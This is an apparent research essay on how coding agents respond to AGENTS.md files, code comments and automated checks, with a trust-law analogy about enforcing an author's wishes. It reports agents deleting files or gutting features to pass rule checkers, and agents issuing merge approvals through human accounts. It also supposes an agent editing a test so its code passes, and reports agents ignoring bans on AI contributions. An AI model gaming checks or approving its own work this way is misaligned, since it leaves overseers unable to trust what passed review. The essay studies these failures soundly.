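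*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the files saved time. The researchers had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 seconds without it, or 28.6% less time. The median amount of text the model wrote also fell by 16.6%, but the median total of text read and written stayed about the same. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct. They only inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

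Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the disagreement with 288 runs on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt. Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance, but the experiment was so small that, by Khatri's estimate, it had more than a 40% chance of missing a true difference of 30 percentage points. His reading of the runs that only just failed is more useful. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. In another, it had the right rule but connected the check wrongly. A file about project conventions wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

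The findings on compliance and success are compatible because instructions can change how an agent works without supplying the skill it lacks, and because the tests in these experiments mostly don't cover what the instructions ask for. In the invoicing program, code that stores $19.99 as a decimal might pass every test, and the harm would appear only after many invoices. A benchmark that runs the tests once would show no benefit from the maintainer's rule even if every agent followed it. When Dang and colleagues supplied the rules in a local file, compliance also went up while task success stayed almost unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers another possible explanation for a flat average, which is that gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

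The results on time and cost are harder to reconcile. The savings Lulla and colleagues found more likely come from the content of the files than from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, which is Khatri's suggestion. A longer prompt should by itself make a run slower. One of Khatri's three repositories, a compiler called opshin, had an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, which cut the average run from about 45 minutes to 34. An instruction to test more thoroughly would make runs longer.

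The choice of tasks and measures may explain some of the remaining difference. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and selected instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. They measured time and text, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and money. But both groups used Codex with closely related models, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether an instruction file makes an agent's work more efficient. Which result is more typical will remain unclear until someone measures time, cost and correctness on the same tasks.

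## How code comments affect what agents write

If the maintainer put the rule in a comment at the top of `billing/invoice.py`, only agents that opened the file would see it, and they would receive it as tool output, which has low authority by default. But they would read it shortly before changing the code it applies to, instead of at the start of the session.

According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents sometimes break a project's written rules because they overlook them, and sometimes because they copy patterns common in the nearby code. A comment is part of the nearby code, so agents might follow it more reliably than a distant instruction file. This is only a guess, because most experiments on comments measure whether a model writes correct code, not whether it obeys the comments.

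### Content and form

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, first compared 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and found no clear relation between how much a model commented and how well it did. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about 81% of the problems, although comments made up 0.1% of Nemotron's output and 71.4% of Gemini's. The amount of commenting doesn't seem to explain much about how agents work in whole repositories either. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that cleaner code changed how much text agents processed, even after the researchers evened out the comments.

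Pan and colleagues tested the effect of a comment's content. Three strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solved each problem and began their code with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the method. The researchers kept only the comments and put them at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model then completed. They used four weaker models, for twelve pairings in total.

The strong model's comments raised the weaker model's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points when the strong model's own solution had passed the tests. Comments from failed solutions did not reliably raise the rate. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length.

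The result for failed solutions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strong models tended to fail on hard problems. Without any comment, the weaker models solved fewer than 11% of those problems, so even a good comment might not have helped. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on a test in which the problems stayed the same. In that test, a model altered one central step in each correct comment so that the method would no longer work, but kept the length and confident tone. On average, only 2.3 of about ten lines changed.

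| Weaker model | Solved without the comment | With the correct comment | With one step made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

One wrong step thus cancelled most or all of the benefit. Changing the form of the comments mattered much less. Comments with their lines in random order kept about two thirds of their effect, and correct comments worked almost as well when the researchers reworded them or made them sound unsure. Replacing specific statements with vague ones did more harm and lowered the results of the two models in that test by 7.0 and 5.3 points.

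A comment may need little content to help, as one of the problems shows. The task was to count the words someone might have meant to type, given that they held down at most one key for too long. Qwen3-8B multiplied numbers it should have added, but it solved the problem when a comment gave the correct sum.

The effect also appeared in a more realistic setting, where the weaker models wrote whole classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) inside real Java repositories. Correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Comments for a different task turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures.

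The size of these effects may not carry over to comments in a repository. The researchers put the comments into the weaker model's own answer, as if it had written them, whereas an agent finds a maintainer's comment in a file. The weaker models were also small, and a strong agent needs less advice about method. The finding more likely to carry over is that a comment helps when it supplies correct information the model would otherwise lack. When Pan and colleagues asked the weaker models to write helpful comments for themselves, the best result recovered only about 24% of the gain.

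### Comments written from faulty code

A comment that accurately describes faulty code can still be useless. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) studied Java functions that developers had repaired on GitHub. For each function, GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence comments about what it did, why it existed, how it worked, how to use it and what conditions it guaranteed. Two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, then tried to repair the faulty versions. The researchers counted only repairs that exactly matched the developers' own, so all the success rates are low.

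Comments written from the repaired function helped models fix bugs. After training on commented code, DeepSeek-Coder matched 12.77% of the repairs when it had comments and 5.09% when it didn't. GPT-4.1, which had no special training for the task, improved from 6.11% without comments to 8.63% with them. But these comments partly revealed the fix, because they described code with the bug already removed. Vitale and colleagues chose this method to imitate a program with ideal documentation.

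When the comments were based on the faulty function instead, the results stayed the same or became slightly worse. The version of CodeT5+ trained without comments fell from 3.26% to 2.92%. This is to be expected, because such a comment describes the mistake as if it were intended. If a bug made the invoicing program store prices as decimals, a later agent might document the function with "stores the price as a decimal". The comment would be accurate, but the next agent would have less reason to suspect a bug.

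Even one clause in an otherwise reasonable comment can lead a model to write the wrong repair. In one example, a function saved a user's answer and then announced the save through an event, a message to other parts of the program. The correct repair was to stop putting the answer's ID into the event. One clause of the comment accurately described the function as putting any errors into the event, and the model's attempted repair put the whole answer there. When the researchers deleted that clause, the model produced the correct repair. This single example doesn't show how often this happens.

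The study also suggests a trade-off for anyone writing comments meant to last. Both models gave the most weight to comments about how a function worked, but programmers have to revise these most often. CodeT5+ still made 91% more exact repairs with the other four kinds of comment than with none, so a departing maintainer could omit implementation details and keep much of the benefit.

### Deliberately misleading comments

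*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict the output of short programs. Comments do not affect a program's output, but comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by an average of 13.47 percentage points across 17 models that answered without working through the steps. False but plausible hints about the result lowered it by 11.11 points.

Telling the models to ignore comments made little difference unless they also reasoned step by step. The instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered directly, and from 70.2% to 82.1% when it reasoned first. The latter was still below the 92.1% it reached when it reasoned first and the code had no misleading comments.

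Models trained to reason at length mostly did better. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 2.3 points to the plausible hints, but OpenAI's o3-mini lost between 11 and 28 points, and lost more when set to reason for longer. On one problem, QwQ-32B worked out the correct output, came to the false hint, recalculated repeatedly, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

Those models are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The models also had to answer from reading alone, while an agent can run the program to see whether a comment is true, though it may not do so. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on programming tasks with faulty premises, some of which were misleading comments. The models pointed out the fault in 12% to 57% of cases on their own, and in 46% to 81% when the prompt asked them to look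 for errors. Current models may well notice more, but a user who suspects that a project's comments are unreliable has good reason to say so in the prompt.

### Comments that command or forbid

Some comments are orders or warnings, such as "do not change this", a to-do note, or a deprecation notice (a warning that a function is going out of use). Direct tests of such comments seem to be very rare, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often current agents obey a "do not change this" comment in a file.

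Researchers have often left these comments aside. Vitale and colleagues removed 20,123 functions containing to-do notes and similar admissions of unfinished work from their data, and Pan and colleagues classified to-do notes as decoration, along with section headings. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models followed rules from system prompts, tool descriptions, project files and other sources, but not from code comments. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested whether models would stop using an outdated function, but it supplied the new specification in the prompt.

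The closest available evidence concerns commented-out code, which is code that a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found such code in 84.6% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They put faulty commented-out code near a gap in a file and had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap. The assistants then produced the same fault 21% to 25% more often on average, depending on the assistant and model.

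With "<Vulnerable>" tags on the old code, the fault became somewhat rarer in three of the four combinations of assistant and model, but more common in the fourth. The tags only labelled the code, so the assistants had to infer what to do about it. An explicit instruction in the prompt, "Do not refer to the commented-out code", had a clearer effect. The table shows how many of 1,000 completions had the fault when the old code was one line below the gap.

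| Assistant and model | No commented-out code | With commented-out code | With the order to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

The researchers report that the order reduced faults by 4.9% to 21.8%, which they judge insufficient. Those percentages count all faults, including the many that the assistants produced when there was no commented-out code. The order removed a larger share of the increase in faults that came with commented-out code: 55% for Copilot with GPT-4o, 29% for Copilot with Claude, 23% for Cursor with Claude, and all of it for Cursor with GPT-4o. The order therefore worked in part, but it came from the prompt, and the same words in a comment might have had less effect.

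The evidence on whether agents obey "do not change this" comments is indirect and conflicting. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, coding assistants were supposed to act on relevant comments. But when Yang and colleagues quoted bans on AI contributions in AGENTS.md, which ranks higher than a comment, agents almost always ignored them. Those bans conflicted with the user's whole task, while a comment protecting one function does so only if the task requires changing that function. A deprecation notice may work better than a plain ban because it often names the replacement, and that sort of specific content helped agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

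A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could give an agent a task whose easiest solution changes a particular function, with the comment "do not change this function" above it. They could then repeat the task with the same sentence in AGENTS.md instead, and again without it. Comparing the results would separate the effect of the words from the effect of where they appear.

### The rule about cents as a comment

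Suppose the maintainer wants to put a comment above the line `amount = 1999`. She considers three versions:

- `# Be careful with money`
- `# Set the amount to 1999`
- `# Integer cents: 1999 means $19.99. Decimals caused rounding errors.`

"Be careful with money" is too vague to help much, and "Set the amount to 1999" only repeats the code. The longest version is the most useful, mainly because it gives the unit. A capable agent probably knows that whole numbers avoid rounding errors, but it can't tell from `1999` alone whether the amount is in cents or dollars. The sentence about rounding errors may be more useful to later editors, since *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) found that recorded reasons help an agent decide which instructions to delete.

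She could add "never change this to a decimal", but nobody knows how much effect that would have, and under OpenAI's ranking a user's explicit request for decimals would still override it.

She should also delete any lines she commented out when she switched to cents, such as `# amount = 19.99`. They are harmless clutter to a human reader, but they could lead an agent to use decimals again. The repository's history keeps them in case anyone needs them.

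A specific comment can also cause harm once it is wrong. If the program later switched to hundredths of a cent, it would store $19.99 as 199900. An agent that trusted the old comment would read the amount as cents and build a payment page that charged the customer $1,999.00. Running the program on a known invoice would expose the error, but only if the agent compared the result with the correct price.

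Agents that never open the file, such as the one building the `refunds` folder, also won't see the comment. The maintainer could copy the comment into every file that handles money, but later editors would have to correct every copy if the unit changed. It would be more practical to put the general rule in AGENTS.md and state the unit once in the code, where the program defines what an amount is.

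## What enforces an author's wishes: automated checks and courts

Unlike comments and instruction files, some files in a repository can help enforce a rule even if the agent ignores or misunderstands it. If the maintainer puts her rule about integer cents into a test, a program runs the test and reports a failure when the agent's code breaks the rule.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. The repository used both written instructions and automated checks. The instructions, in AGENTS.md and eleven task guides, worked only if the model followed them. A hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set moment, inspected every shell command and blocked destructive ones. A linter ran 17 checks before git, the program that records the history, accepted a commit. Another hook ran after each edit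 in Claude Code, but it only printed a reminder about related files, which the agent could ignore.

### From a sentence to a check

To turn "store all amounts as integer cents" into a check, the maintainer has to decide what a program should look for, because a program can't simply recognise an amount of money. She could set a linter to reject every number with a decimal point in the folder `billing`, along with every use of `float`, Python's usual type for such numbers. She could also write a test that creates an invoice and examines the result:

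```python
def test_amount_is_integer_cents():
    invoice = create_invoice(price=19.99)
    assert type(invoice.amount) is int
    assert invoice.amount == 1999
```

Each `assert` line makes the test fail if its condition is false. The type condition is needed because Python treats 1999 and 1999.0 as equal. The table shows how the two checks would handle code an agent might write.

| The agent's code | Linter | Test |
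|---|---|---|
| `amount = 19.99` when creating an invoice | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| `amount = int(price * 100)` when creating an invoice | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| `share = amount / 3` when splitting an invoice | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| `amount = 19.99` in the new folder `refunds` | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| `tax_rate = 0.07` in `billing` | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Amounts in whole hundredths of a cent | Accepts it | Rejects it |

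The line with `int(price * 100)` appears to follow the rule but charges the customer a cent too little when the price is 19.99, because Python calculates 19.99 × 100 as 1998.9999999999998 and `int` cuts off the fraction. The linter accepts the line because it contains no decimal number. Division in Python also produces a decimal type, and the test doesn't catch that because it never splits an invoice. The linter also flags the tax rate, which is a false alarm because the rate isn't an amount of money.

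Prices below one cent are a harder problem for a rule meant to last. At the company that charges $0.0004 per text message, an agent that switches to hundredths of a cent fails the maintainer's test, while one that rounds every charge to zero passes both checks. A check can therefore raise one probability in the chain, that agents follow the rule, while lowering another, that following it still serves its purpose.

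A test also enforces a rule only in the code it runs. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how many of the lines that agents changed in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were run by existing tests. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none.

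### What ContextCov did

Writing such checks by hand for every line of an instruction file would take a long time. *ContextCov* describes a tool that generates them. The tool splits the file into single rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each rule to make sense on its own and sorts the rules by the kind of check they need. A coding agent then writes the checks.

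The tool enforces rules about commands by putting a small program in front of the real command. If an agent working on Microsoft's editor VS Code types `npm run compile`, which that project forbids, the small program prints the rule instead of running the command. The tool enforces rules about code by searching the structure of the source files for forbidden patterns, and it checks rules about architecture against a map of which files import which. A language model judges rules that depend on what the code is for, such as a ban on using another component's storage, but it can only issue warnings.

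The experiment used GPT-5.2 as the agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, always with an AGENTS.md in its context. In the first of three arrangements, the agent received no feedback. In the second, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the agent's work against the file and criticised it. In the third, the generated checks reported violations. With either kind of feedback, the agent could make up to five rounds of corrections.

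| Arrangement | Final changes with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and generated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but it was measured with the same checks that corrected the agent. An agent that can see the checks and try again should score better on them. The critic model's review of the final changes supports this caution. It found no fault in 29.2% of those made with AGENTS.md alone and 30.1% of those made with the checks. Either the critic assessed different things, as *ContextCov* suggests, or the improvement was limited to what the checks could measure.

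The checks raised some false alarms. The tool ran them on the existing code of the twelve projects and reported 5,435 possible violations. People examined 384 of these and confirmed 82.81%, so about one in six of those examined was a false alarm. Some arose because the tool was deliberately designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, if a file recommends the package manager pnpm, the tool blocks three rival programs everywhere, even where the file's author might not have minded them.

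A language model had also written the instruction files, using the projects' documentation and existing linter settings. Such files probably contain more checkable rules than files people write themselves. The figures also count whole changes with no violations, so they aren't comparable with the average Voria and colleagues found for individual instructions. The result for solved tasks is more independent, because it comes from SWE-bench's own tests. It suggests at least that the checks didn't hinder the work.

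### Satisfying a check without doing the work

A check can backfire if an agent finds an easier way to pass it than its author intended. Wynter (*Fixed or Deleted?*, 2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and asked agents to repair them. Each pull request added a small feature, and a repair counted only if the code compiled and the feature was still there.

Agents working alone repaired 26% to 46% of the pull requests, depending on the model. With reports from an external checker, they repaired 69% to 93%. The checker is a product of Wynter's own company. The comparison also favoured it because agents with the checker had a list of specific findings and sometimes a second session, while the others had only a general instruction to review the change. However, *ContextCov* found a result in the same direction.

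When a new file broke a rule, agents often deleted the file, which removed the feature along with the violation. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, did this in 44 of its 125 runs without the checker. The checker normally reports such deletions too, and Wynter tested what happened when that function was off.

| Model | Runs with a feature removed, deletion reports on | Deletion reports off |
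|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 125 | 19 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 125 | 29 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 125 | 17 of 125 |

This comparison is stronger than the one between agents with and without the checker, because everything else stayed the same. Even with deletion reports, the checker didn't detect when agents in two Python projects kept the new file but removed the part of it that did the work.

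An incomplete check can also lead an agent to miss errors it would otherwise fix. One pull request had broken four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired only that call. Without the checker, it had repaired all four calls every time. If the maintainer's linter covers only `billing`, an agent may take a clean report as evidence that amounts in `refunds` are fine too.

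Off-the-shelf tools wouldn't have saved much effort here. Nine free ones, with their usual settings and no information about each project's own rules, detected 8 of Wynter's 31 violations. Such tools are better suited to common conventions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 58 cases in which an instruction file repeated rules that a linter normally enforces, such as an 80-character limit on lines. A project can easily move such rules from the file to a linter, but someone who knows the project has to write a project-specific check such as the one for cents.

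### Who can remove a check

The maintainer's test is a file in the repository, so anyone who can change the code can also change the test. An agent whose code fails the test can edit `1999` to `19.99` in the test file in the same commit. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which pull requests made with agents more often added tests, while those written by people more often changed or deleted existing ones. Many of those deletions were presumably legitimate, but the comparison suggests that human editors are at least as great a threat to her test as agents are.

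Where a check runs also affects how hard it is to bypass. A hook that runs before a commit is usually installed on one person's computer. Cloning the repository doesn't automatically install it, and git has an option to skip it. A project can run the same check on a server and set GitHub to block any merge until it passes. An agent with ordinary permissions can't change that setting, but an administrator can.

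In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's explicit approval to edit a rule or a check. This protects a rule from the agents but not from the owner, so a maintainer who leaves has to rely on the next owner to keep her rules.

### Why a trustee obeys

The widow's brother is also physically able to disobey. The house is in his name, and he could sell it and spend the money on himself. But the grandchildren can take him to court, and that restrains him. The remedies in the Vermont Legislature's *Remedies for breach of trust* are typical. A court can order a trustee to perform his duties, repay money or restore property. It can demand accounts, suspend or remove him, or put someone else in charge of the property. It can also forbid a breach that hasn't happened yet, so if the grandchildren learn of the planned sale in time, they can ask the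 court to stop it.

The brother's duties are fiduciary, so he must use his powers for the beneficiaries and not for himself. Florida's trust code, as summarised by Jimerson Firm (2023), requires a trustee to act in good faith and in line with the trust's terms and purposes and the beneficiaries' interests. This leaves him choices, such as whether to let the house or sell it to pay school fees. Penner (2021), in *Justifying (or Not) the Office of Trusteeship*, prefers to call this leeway "judgment" instead of the usual "discretion", because a trustee has no personal freedom in it and must choose what he judges best for the beneficiaries, considering only their interests.

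Since enforcement starts with a complaint, a trust normally needs someone entitled to complain. The classic case on this rule, the beneficiary principle, is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1805). A woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Lord Eldon reasoned that a court must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust, and to run it itself if the trustee dies. It could do neither with purposes this vague. The law makes an exception for charity, but the woman's words covered much more than that. Nobody questioned the bishop's honesty, but the gift failed because nobody could have shown that he was breaking its terms. The money went to her next of kin.

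Some instructions to agents have the same defect. *ContextCov* gives the example "ensure a clean architecture", whose author can't know what a model will take "clean" to mean. No test could show that an agent had disobeyed it. "No decimal numbers in `billing`" expresses what the maintainer cares about less well, but a violation is easy to prove.

Charitable trusts don't need named beneficiaries because the attorney general enforces them. For a trust with a non-charitable purpose, the settlor may have to provide an enforcer. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, designs a trust that would have restricted access to the novelist's private letters after her death. Because letters can't sue, the design includes a private person to hold the trustee to the terms. People typically use the same kind of trust to leave money for the care of their pets.

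Crawford argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) that the beneficiary principle was always about enforcement, since it ensured that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee. On this view, a pet trust with a good enforcer meets the need that Lord Eldon identified. But Crawford warns that purpose trusts shift power to trustees, and recommends that trustees face stricter duties and more oversight.

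### Letters of wishes and new trustees

Settlors also express wishes that nobody can enforce. Suppose the widow leaves her brother a letter saying she hopes the money will go to practical subjects before philosophy. Lawyers call this a letter of wishes. Penner quotes an English law firm's advice that such letters aren't binding but have strong moral weight, and that trustees should have good reason to depart from them. The main attraction of these letters is flexibility, because a living settlor can replace the letter without changing the trust.

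An AGENTS.md is more like a letter of wishes than the terms of a trust, because it guides whoever has the power to act, and departing from it has no legal consequence. But courts look at a letter's substance rather than its title, and Penner notes that if a letter is commanding enough, a court may find that it is really part of the trust's terms. An instruction in an AGENTS.md, however, remains guidance even if a maintainer writes NEVER in capitals, and it becomes binding only when someone builds a check to enforce it.

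Trusts are most durable against a change of trustee. The widow's terms can outlast her brother because the duties belong to the office, whoever fills it. If nobody suitable is willing to serve, a court can find a replacement, and in the United Kingdom the Public Trustee, a state official, is the last resort. Penner contrasts this with an ordinary agent in the legal sense, such as someone hired to sell a car. The owner can dismiss that person at any time and hire another on entirely different terms.

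AI agents are easier to replace than trustees, and users replace them all the time, but a new agent does not take over an office with set duties, as a new trustee does. How far a new model follows the maintainer's instruction depends on its own training, whatever the previous model did.

### Whether beneficiaries can end the trust

The beneficiaries a settlor relies on to enforce her trust may not want what she wanted. Suppose all the grandchildren are adults, have finished school, and would like to sell the house and divide the money. English and American law differ on whether they can.

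The English answer comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), which *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) covers in detail. A will left East India Company stock on trust for a child. The trustees were to save the income and hand everything over when he turned 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for the whole fund, and the court gave it to him. Lord Langdale saw no reason to make him wait, because nobody else had any claim to the property.

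Later courts extended this into a general rule that beneficiaries can end a trust against its terms if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all the property, and all agree. A settlor can prevent this by giving someone else a possible share, but not just by forbidding it. If the widow's terms leave part of the money to any grandchildren born later, the existing grandchildren aren't entitled to everything and can't simply divide it.

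Judges have justified the rule by saying that property belongs to those entitled to it and no longer to the person who gave it away. They have also said that refusing the young man would be futile, because he could have sold his future right to the fund at once, though at a poor price. According to Wilde, neither explanation fits all the cases, and the House of Lords once remarked that the courts seemed to have assumed the point more than decided it. Wilde also argues, against the general view, that courts have some discretion to refuse.

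The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declined to follow the English cases in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889). Wilbur Claflin's will gave his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. After receiving the first payment, Adelbert sued for the remainder. The court accepted that the money was his and that no one else had an interest in it, but refused to release it early. His father had been free to attach conditions to his own property as long as they broke no rule of law or public policy, and nothing had happened that he hadn't foreseen. The court also thought the delay had some use, because Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while trustees held it.

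American law developed this into the material purpose doctrine, under which beneficiaries can't end a trust by themselves while an important purpose of the settlor is still unfulfilled. The *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for all the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, takes up *Claflin*'s principles, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *Trust Modification*.

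A purpose in this sense is more than a wish that the trust last. The law firm McLane's *Probate Litigation* explains it as the settlor's underlying motivation, and quotes a warning that any wider reading would go too far in "preferring the dead over the living". If the widow wanted to pay for schooling that is now over, her grandchildren have a good case for ending the trust, even in America, but they may not if she also wanted to keep a spendthrift grandson from getting his share too early.

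Under the Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, a court approves ending such a trust, even against a material purpose, if the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent and the court finds that ending it is in the beneficiaries' best interests. The beneficiaries can't use this route after the settlor dies, because it requires the settlor's consent.

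Repositories give the living more power over an author's wishes than *Saunders v Vautier* does. In England, every beneficiary has to agree before they can set aside the settlor's terms, but in a repository, one person with permission to commit can delete the maintainer's line. That person may never have used the program and doesn't have to tell the businesses that rely on it. Repositories also have no equivalent of *Claflin*, because nobody has to show that a rule's purpose has ended before removing it, though a conscientious editor could still ask whether it has.

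### What stands behind an instruction file

An instruction file has no beneficiary with standing (a recognised right to bring a case), so nobody can ask a court to order an agent to follow AGENTS.md. A customer who pays too much because an agent stored prices as decimals may have a claim against the business that sent the invoice, but that claim would be about the overcharge.

The remedies against a trustee wouldn't work on an agent anyway. A trustee knows when he makes a decision that he can lose his own money and his position. A model has no money to repay losses, and its maker sells it to thousands of other projects whatever happens in this one. Switching to another model may improve future work, but it doesn't correct the old invoices. Whether an agent obeys the file therefore depends on the model's training and on whatever checks the project runs.

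An automated check is better than a court in some respects. It runs on every change with little effort and can stop an error before any customer pays, whereas beneficiaries have to discover a breach, find a lawyer and wait. But a court, unlike a test for `1999`, can consider what the settlor was trying to achieve. A trustee who gave the house away to escape a burdensome duty would still have to answer to the grandchildren, while an agent that deletes a file to satisfy a linter answers to nobody unless a person notices.

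### The maintainer as enforcer

In an open-source project, the enforcer could be the current maintainer, who reviews each change and has the authority to refuse it. If an agent's pull request stores amounts as decimals, the maintainer can send it back, which is quicker than a lawsuit.

There is good evidence that such reviewers have power over agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories, where almost all the agents' work came from one product, Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests. Projects merged 95% of those and 12% of the rest. Approval mattered less for people's pull requests, since projects merged 61% of those that nobody else had approved.

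Other samples show much weaker supervision. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, on average, projects merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests without any human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found reviews on 71.08% of agents' pull requests, but in 57.63% of those cases all the reviewers were agents too. These figures probably understate human attention, since people may read changes without leaving a comment. Still, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of agents' merged pull requests, which is close to a trustee approving his own financial accounts.

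Even a recorded approval may not show that a person decided anything. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology start-up where agents worked through human accounts, and found that agents had issued approval and merge commands. The commands alone don't show whether a person had told the agents to approve.

Better supervision would answer these objections, but it wouldn't give the reviewer a court's duties. A judge enforcing a trust must apply the settlor's terms, or a rule of law that overrides them, whatever the judge thinks of the widow's plans. The current maintainer has no such duty to her predecessor. She enforces the rule about cents only as long as she agrees with it or sees no reason to question it. If an agent proposes decimals and she likes the idea, she can approve the change and delete the test.

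## What agents do with out-of-date instructions

Suppose the maintainer's successor changes the invoicing program to store amounts in hundredths of a cent but leaves the line "store all amounts as integer cents" in AGENTS.md. If an agent follows that line when adding a refund feature, it stores a $19.99 refund as 1999. The rest of the program treats that number as hundredths of a cent and pays the customer about 20 cents.

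### How a true line becomes false

When the maintainer wrote her line, it was an instruction to agents and an accurate description of how the program stored money. Her successor's change made the description false but left the wording of the instruction the same. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages". A team might write this while all its code uses `print`, then forget about it when switching to `logging`, Python's standard tool for such messages.

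An out-of-date instruction is harder to notice when it is worded as a command than as a description. An agent that reads "The code uses print" can open the code and see that the description is false. A command can't be true or false, so an agent that finds code that doesn't match it can easily conclude that the code is wrong.

That conclusion is sometimes correct, because teams also write commands that their code has never followed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes a project with the rule "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it", whose code still imported MUI, a library of web page components, in 132 places. The second half of the rule shows that it is a goal, but most rules of this kind contain no such hint.

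Lines can go stale even in busy projects with many maintainers. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for web interfaces, one of its files for agents still listed React 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository required agents to update a document that no longer existed.

### How many lines are out of date

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) applies an existing documentation checker to 612 instruction files from 356 repositories. The checker looks for names of functions, files and other parts of the code, and flags a name as stale if it was in the code when the instruction file was first committed but is no longer there. It flagged at least one name in 82 repositories, or 23.0%. In the program dagu, for example, a CLAUDE.md file still named the function `runDAGs`,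 which had disappeared from the code.

Only 230 of 18,048 individual references (1.27%) were possibly stale, and the typical affected repository had just one. When one of the researchers examined 50 of the flagged references, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. On the other hand, the checker ignored every name that people had added to a file after its first version. Treude and Baltes therefore treat 23.0% as evidence that such checks can work, not as a precise measure of how common the problem is.

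Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the day someone wrote them. The researchers also followed 44,732 correct mentions, for a median of 1.7 months, and found that they went stale at a rate of 0.99% per month. If that rate stayed constant, about 11% would go stale within a year:

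1 − 0.9901¹² ≈ 0.11

The rate at which mentions go stale may not stay constant. Half of the mentions that went stale did so within 20 days, and Ghimire and Damian infer that staleness comes early. But they didn't observe most of the mentions for long enough to see whether they went stale later.

People had removed or corrected 61% of the stale mentions by the end of the study, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days. So a stale mention tends to remain if whoever changes the code doesn't fix it right away, and the maintainer's successor takes over too late to do that.

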